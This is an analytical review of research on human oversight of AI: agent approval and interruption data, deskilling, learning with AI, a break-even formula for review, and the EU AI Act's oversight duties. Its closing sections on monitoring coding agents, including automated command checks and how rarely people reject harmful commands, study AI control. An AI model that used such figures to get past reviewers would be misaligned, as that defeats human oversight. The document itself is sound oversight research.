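People who use one AI system for months may learn things that a quiz doesn't measure, such as which tasks the system usually gets wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has an unusually large dataset on this from Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Users could approve each action or let the agent act without asking, and could interrupt it at any time. A "turn" is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.

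| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who approve each command have less need to interrupt because they can reject a bad one before it runs.

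The change in approvals probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions, because that would require a big difference between the two methods. Suppose each method has a fixed interruption rate, and sessions contain the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. Experienced users probably changed in other ways too, perhaps by attempting harder tasks, and the same report finds that people interrupt more on complex tasks.

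Asking people to approve fewer steps weakens supervision only if they were examining those steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

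By that measure, a person who skips the requests and reviews the finished work may give up little protection. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have been less careful than people who were. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### What usage data cannot show

Anthropic's data on approvals and interruptions don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. A user may interrupt to stop a serious mistake or just because they changed their mind. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers notice errors by showing them harmless but materially incorrect proposals, and blocking those actions before they take effect.

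Counting interruptions also misses other kinds of supervision. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions by real users, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but corrected it even more often after it had finished. Fewer interventions can also accompany better performance. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

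The comparison between new and experienced users doesn't show how any individual changed. People who kept using the tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Some may have taken time to find the setting that turns approvals off. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so a new user who approves few steps may not have chosen to.

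Time with the tool is also different from skill at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and 5 in novice sessions. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Working in software mattered less, with success rates of 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for everyone else.

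Experts therefore seemed to delegate more to the agent, whereas in most advice experiments they accept less from an algorithm. Both can be true, because an expert can give precise instructions for a long task and still reject a bad result. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by who corrected whom, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

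## Will people trained with AI be able to check it?

Most of the experienced doctors and other professionals in the studies so far learned their work before AI could help with it. Their successors will increasingly learn with AI from the start. Clinicians' experience seems to partly protect them from wrong advice, so it matters whether people who train with AI will still gain that expertise. Researchers can randomly assign people to train with or without AI, unlike birth year, which they can't assign.

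Experts who use AI might lose the skills they need to check it because they stop practising them, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners might never acquire those skills, or might learn different ones, such as describing a task precisely, that may not help them notice when the result is wrong.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced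 with those done without AI in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who use AI.

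This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests this extra work might explain the result. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took.

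The patients may have changed too. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for sex and whether patients were over 60, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If doctors had become careless only on days without AI, the rate on AI days should have been at least as high as before. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. A general habit of relying on AI could have done the same, if doctors searched less carefully every day and the system only partly made up for it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

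Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort more than ability, and it might reverse quickly.

### What happened in Norway after doctors stopped using AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether the effect lasts. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

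| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland, 0.69, is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The comparison is imprecise because the two studies counted different growths.

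Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using it. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers.) A temporary effect could still matter a great deal, because people who supervise AI at work usually use it every day, which is closer to the Polish situation than to the last phase in Norway.

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better afterwards than before. They might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. The trial had no comparison group learning without AI during that time, so it can't show whether AI kept them from improving. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

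### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio with or without an AI assistant. Trio is a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, and none of the programmers had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and the assistant could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

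The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.01), a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic's summary, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. AI didn't save a significant amount of time either. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Anyone who learns something new with AI therefore risks not acquiring the skill, including people who trained long before AI existed.

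The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they used the assistant:

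| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

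The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use AI, so these averages don't show that it does no harm when people ask for explanations. Those who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers who would have scored well above 67% without AI, in which case AI could have lowered their scores too.

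The experiment was also short, measuring what people knew after about an hour with a new library, whereas professional skill takes months or years to develop. Participants also didn't have to review AI-written code and decide whether to accept it.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped people learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards (p = 0.021). A week later, when no one could use AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard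 deviations in later work without AI.

The instructions may explain much of the contrast. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could, which rewards handing the work to AI. Contractor and Reyes told students they would have to show what they had learned and that their pay depended on it. Among those who used AI, 61% used it only to support their own work and 9% used it only to do the work for them. In the first session, that 9% wrote much better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later.

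Experiments that randomly assigned the type of AI help provide stronger evidence that it matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school students learning mathematics. An AI tutor that would give answers improved their practice work by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints improved practice work by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that steered learners towards using AI for explanations or hints, and later test scores rose in four of them.

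Just having an answer available can do harm. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Across this series of experiments, which had 1,222 participants, Fan puts the average loss at about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions.

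Evidence from law is more encouraging. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. Students who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers, they also did better on later work without AI. But that work used the same legal sources, so the students may have understood this problem better without becoming better at reading law.

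Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial with patent lawyers, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. If that result holds elsewhere, AI may improve skills most in people who are already skilled. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers would also receive training in how to use the tool, so the gain may not come from the AI alone.

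### Acquiring a different skill

People who learn with AI may spend less time on routine details and more on larger questions. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, developers in 12 of 13 accounts said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use. They still asked about the company's conventions, its business rules and the overall design of its software. Most also thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

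This could be a good trade. A reviewer who understands what a program is for may notice that the AI solved the wrong problem, even without remembering the syntax. But the interviews show only that the developers' questions changed, not that these developers know more about design than earlier juniors did or can find a subtle bug. So the evidence that people acquire a useful new skill is much weaker than the evidence that they can fail to acquire an old one.

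### Do people who use AI more think less critically?

Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, and found that younger people relied on AI more and did worse on critical thinking. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys can't establish that AI was the cause.

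A link like this can appear even if AI has no effect. Suppose younger people average 60 on a reasoning test and older people 70, for reasons unrelated to AI, and 80% of the young but only 20% of the old use AI heavily. With equal numbers of young and old, heavy users would average 62 and everyone else 68. Researchers can adjust for age, but heavy users may also differ in education, occupation or how much they enjoy hard thinking. People who dislike hard thinking have more reason to use AI. A single survey also can't separate the effects of being young from those of growing up with AI.

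Asking people about their own thinking has further problems. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean less ability, since people also put less effort into long division when they use a calculator. People are also poor judges of how AI affects them. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who used AI learned more but rated their knowledge no higher. Students who weren't allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised their second-session score by 25.5 points, but the actual effect was 3.9.

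Most young adults in a nationally representative survey reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) said that AI makes people lazier and less capable. In the paper's randomised experiment, an AI writing tool reduced effort, but people's writing skill improved.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

People can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap came mainly from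 reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Jobs more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which contain few small firms. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

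Other studies have found much smaller effects, or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three from 2025 that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business guide, an Anthropic study from March 2026 found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and less exposed workers. The study also found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to find work in exposed jobs, but this result was only marginally significant. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have also found lower hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom.

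These results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses, since total employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Hiring can easily fall without raising unemployment figures, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job or go back to university.

### Would fewer juniors mean fewer reviewers?

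Even if AI is the cause, a shortage of able reviewers would take a long time to appear. A profession that hires 100 people a year, each of whom works for 40 years and can review others' work after ten, would have 3,000 reviewers. If hiring fell permanently by 19% in 2023, the number of reviewers wouldn't start to fall until 2033. It would reach 2,810 in 2043 and 2,430 in 2063. The decline would start much sooner in a profession that trains reviewers in two years.

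That decline would happen only if hiring stayed low for decades and the people who missed out didn't learn the work another way, such as at a smaller firm or by starting a few years later. Employers would also have to turn away candidates regardless of ability. If they still hired the best applicants, the number of good reviewers would fall by less than 19%. The fall would create a shortage only if the need for reviewers didn't also shrink.

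Losing junior work would weaken people's ability to check AI only if that work is what teaches them to check. According to Fan, several economists have modelled this concern, with AI taking over the simple tasks through which beginners pick up unwritten knowledge. The concern is plausible for jobs in which juniors work closely with experienced colleagues, but less so where they mostly do repetitive work that teaches them little. Juniors who are hired may also learn less than earlier recruits if they hand most of their work to AI, so a profession's reviewing skill could decline even if its number of reviewers does not.

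### Can people learn to check without doing the work?

Employers might not need junior posts to train reviewers if they could teach checking directly. Ordinary work with AI teaches this slowly. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a trainee who reviews 100 answers sees about five wrong ones and may never find out which ones they missed. A trainer could instead use 100 old cases with known answers, make half of the AI's answers wrong, and give feedback on every decision. The trainee would then see 50 wrong answers instead of about five.

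In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who did the work themselves became better at finding errors, which suggests that people need to do the work to learn to check it. But if they improved because they ran into more errors, training could deliberately expose people to errors instead. General training in AI seems insufficient, since AI-trained physicians still did badly when given ChatGPT output with planted errors.

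The closest test of direct practice is *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). In this study, 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims from evidence cards, without an AI answer. People who practised with the evidence first did no better than those who saw the answer first, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052). Every group practised, so the study can't show whether practice helped. The AI was also always right, so nobody practised catching its mistakes.

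Direct training has its own risks. Trainees who get used to an AI that is wrong half the time may reject too much good advice from one that is wrong 5% of the time. They may also learn to spot the kind of error that trainers plant, while the errors that remain in better AI systems become harder to see. A good trial would randomly assign beginners to learn by doing the work themselves, by checking output for planted errors, or by both. Months later, it would give them real AI output and count the errors they missed and the right answers they rejected.

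## Where does human oversight hold up in organisations?

A bank or hospital that has someone check an AI system's recommendations usually expects the reviewer and the AI together to make fewer mistakes than the AI alone. That happens only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling correct recommendations, with each kind of mistake weighted by the harm it does.

### A break-even point for review

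Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. When it is right, the decision is still right after review in a share p of cases. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it in a share q. The accuracy of the reviewed decisions is then

ap + (1 − a)q

Review beats the AI alone if this is greater than a, which rearranges to

a < q / (1 − p + q)

The expression on the right is the reviewer's break-even point. If the AI is more accurate than that, the organisation would make fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. The mammography experiment, in which radiologists saw suggestions that were sometimes wrong, provides values for p and q.

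| Radiologists | p | q | Break-even AI accuracy | Accuracy after review if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 79% |

If an AI read 90 out of 100 mammograms correctly, the very experienced group would correct between four and five of its ten errors but replace about 16 of its 90 correct answers with wrong ones.

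Experience raises the break-even point mainly because more experienced reviewers catch a larger share of the AI's errors (q). The share of right answers they spoil (p) is almost the same in all three groups. But p matters more as the AI becomes more accurate. If a reviewer catches 45.5% of errors, review lowers overall accuracy once the reviewer spoils more than 2.4% of the right answers from an AI that is 95% accurate, or more than about one in 220 from an AI that is 99% accurate.

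These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncorrected AI error costs M and a spoiled right answer costs S, review reduces the total cost when

(1 − a) × q × M > a × (1 − p) × S

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, M would have to be more than about 7 times S for the very experienced radiologists, 14 times for the moderately experienced and 19 times for the inexperienced. The actual ratio depends on whether the mistakes are missed cancers or false alarms. A missed cancer may well be more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, but the AI's wrong suggestion can also be a false alarm, and a reviewer who changes a right answer to a wrong one can miss a cancer. The reviewer's time also counts against review.

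The break-even points are also specific to that experiment. The researchers planted the errors, which may have been easier or harder to notice than a real system's. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. With a more accurate system, people may look for errors less carefully, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot, both of which would lower q. But people may also learn to overrule an accurate system less often, which would raise p. The 72% break-even point for very experienced radiologists therefore may not apply to other AI systems, and an employer would have to measure p and q with its own.

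### Reviewing only some cases

The same formula applies to any subset of cases, so a reviewer can sometimes improve on an AI's answers in its hardest cases even when the AI is too accurate for the reviewer to improve on overall. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 mammograms and gets 900 right. It is right on only 60 of the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and on 840 of the other 900.

| Arrangement | Right answers out of 1,000 |
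|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 |
| Very experienced reader reviews everything | 786 |
| Very experienced reader reviews the 100 uncertain cases | 908 |
| Inexperienced reader reviews the 100 uncertain cases | 896 |

With selective review, the very experienced reader adds 8 right answers instead of losing 114. The inexperienced reader still does slight harm, because 60% is above their break-even point of 49%.

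This example assumes that p and q are the same on the uncertain cases, which may be harder for people too. It also leaves 60 of the AI's 100 errors unchecked. If those confident errors are the dangerous ones, the organisation needs another way to find them.

A reviewer could instead check every case but overrule the AI only when they have strong evidence against it. The benefit of the review then depends on how often they are right in the cases they overrule, not on their overall accuracy. Studies of hiring and sentencing give some idea of how well people choose those cases at work.

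### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a better rating (green is best, then yellow, then red) went unhired. Managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner. The median worker stayed 99 days, so the loss was about a week, but turnover is expensive in these jobs because new workers spend their first weeks in paid training.

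A manager might make an exception for a good reason that the test can't capture, such as an impressive interview. If so, the applicants hired as exceptions should have outperformed those they displaced. Hoffman and colleagues checked this with applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive workers either.

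The test kept some of its value even where managers made more exceptions than average. At locations with an average exception rate, people hired after the test was introduced stayed about 26% longer than comparable earlier hires, and at locations one standard deviation above the average, they stayed about 9% longer.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that managers overruled the test too often. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. This is less of a worry because the result held when they looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. The firms also didn't randomly assign discretion to managers. Even if the average exception was a mistake, some were probably right, so limiting each manager to a few exceptions might work better than banning them.

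### Judges

It is harder to say whether a judge's override is a mistake, because the judge and the algorithm may have different aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined a risk score that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, while leaving the final decision to judges.

The score affected sentencing. Offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version (2024), they conclude that the scores did not detectably improve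 public safety or reduce incarceration.

Much of the disagreement concerned young defendants. They are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gave them high risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points.

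We can't use the break-even formula to determine whether the judges were right, because it works only when everyone agrees on what a right answer is. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists moral qualms about algorithmic decisions among several causes of aversion, alongside a desire for control and the belief that experts have unique knowledge. Making the algorithm more accurate is unlikely to reduce overrides made on moral grounds. An organisation that wants fewer of them has to decide which aim should take priority.

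Judges vary even where the aim is clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, covers several studies of bail decisions, in which judges mainly consider whether a defendant will fail to appear or commit another crime. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailings by up to 41.9%. But in data from the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, the tool misclassified defendants more often than judges did on their own and recommended cash bail too readily. Both results could be true because the tools were different.

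A third study in the review, by Rambachan, estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's only where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to judges, but replacing all decisions had ambiguous results. A 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues, also in the review, examined judges' overrides of an algorithm and found that some judges outperformed it. Both results suggest giving discretion to the people who use it well instead of setting one rule for everybody.

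Those people are hard to identify, though. A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have committed a crime if released, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. An organisation that looks only at observed outcomes may credit a reviewer with overrides that were no better than chance.

### Officials and police officers

Civil servants don't seem especially deferential to algorithms. In a series of Dutch experiments, people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Ordinary citizens were more likely to follow it when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The 1,345 civil servants sampled didn't show this bias, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory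 algorithm in childcare benefits had just made officials more alert to it.

*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive-policing system, found that officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. This tendency can protect officers from a faulty system, but it also prevents a good system from correcting their mistakes. An officer who accepted advice only when they already agreed with it would make the same decisions without the system.

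### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which used older, non-generative AI. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers made small checks. Both papers report Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

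| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the analysis | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two. The break-even formula predicts this when the AI is stronger and people overrule it too freely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights that, in the 2024 results, the combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

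Progress in AI hasn't removed the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. But the newer and much larger set of studies shows a loss again.

The second comparison is a harsh test because the combination has to beat whichever scored higher, the person or the AI. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher in any given experiment by luck. The 2026 figure also rests on only 171 effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies.

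Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the results were better than those of people alone and those of whichever of the two did better alone. They stress that this finding is exploratory. Researchers may have divided the work mainly on tasks that suited it, so an employer can't assume that dividing other tasks will help.

In medicine, some writers have taken these results as an argument against supervision. Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that having doctors correct AI's errors is likely to worsen its performance once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also cited a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They acknowledge that most of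 the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The argument is plausible where a doctor reviews every case and freely overrules the AI. It is weaker where the doctor sees only the cases on which the AI is unreliable, because review could improve results on those cases even if it worsens them on average across all cases.

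### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Human oversight could do harm even if reviewers never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people can't do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies appear to solve the problem and so legitimise algorithms that governments should perhaps not be using at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can then blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

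Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Some people do catch algorithms' errors. The judges who beat the algorithm did, and so did the very experienced radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, who were barely affected by the AI's false marks on brain scans. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not the demand for evidence, because an agency with able reviewers should find it easy to pass Green's test.

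A second reply is that oversight serves purposes other than accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit can ask an official to explain and reconsider the decision, which is hard to do with a risk score. This seems to me to support oversight rules only where the official has the time and power to change the decision.

Human oversight can also affect whether the public sees an algorithm as legitimate. Sunstein and Gaffe warn that agencies may face serious public resistance when they adopt algorithms, even accurate ones. Keeping a person involved might reassure the public enough for a good system to be adopted, but it would reassure them just as much about a bad one, which is Green's worry.

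Institutions, too, can approve things they don't understand, and a system may change after its approval. But an agency has an advantage over an individual reviewer because it can spend months on one decision with all the test results in front of it. By contrast, the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green describing overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

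### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include some in employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to:

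- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

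The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems to pose a serious risk of the kind the Act covers, the organisation must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities.

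These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same law weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

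The Act partly answers Green by requiring overseers to have authority and support as well as be present, and by making the organisation responsible for monitoring the system as a whole. But neither article sets a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they catch. A company could arguably comply even if its overseers' p and q make decisions worse. The word "effectively" in Article 14 might allow a stricter reading, and the Commission's guidelines on these articles could adopt one.

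The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is probably the least useful part, since neither warnings nor general AI training seems enough to make people catch errors.

### Approving what an agent does

The formula describes a person who receives advice and then decides. The problem changes when an AI agent takes actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and a person may have to approve them.

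If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a supervisor who spends ten seconds on each needs more than five and a half hours a day to review them. If two of those actions are harmful and the supervisor rejects only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they will stop about one harmful action every four days.

Wrongly rejecting an agent's action usually does less harm than wrongly rejecting advice. If a radiologist wrongly overrules an AI, a patient may get the wrong diagnosis, but if a supervisor wrongly blocks a command, the agent may only have to ask again. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when almost every action is harmless. A supervisor who rejects 3% of the harmless actions will cause about 60 needless interruptions a day, or 220 for each harmful action they stop. That many interruptions are worthwhile if the harmful action would have wiped a customer database,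 but not if it would have misnamed a file.

The same supervisor could do better by looking at less. Imagine an automatic filter that selects 100 of the 2,000 actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. At three minutes each, the supervisor needs five hours. If they recognise half of the harmful actions they see, they will stop 40% of the total, about three times as many as before. (I made up these numbers, and a bad filter could do worse than no filter.)

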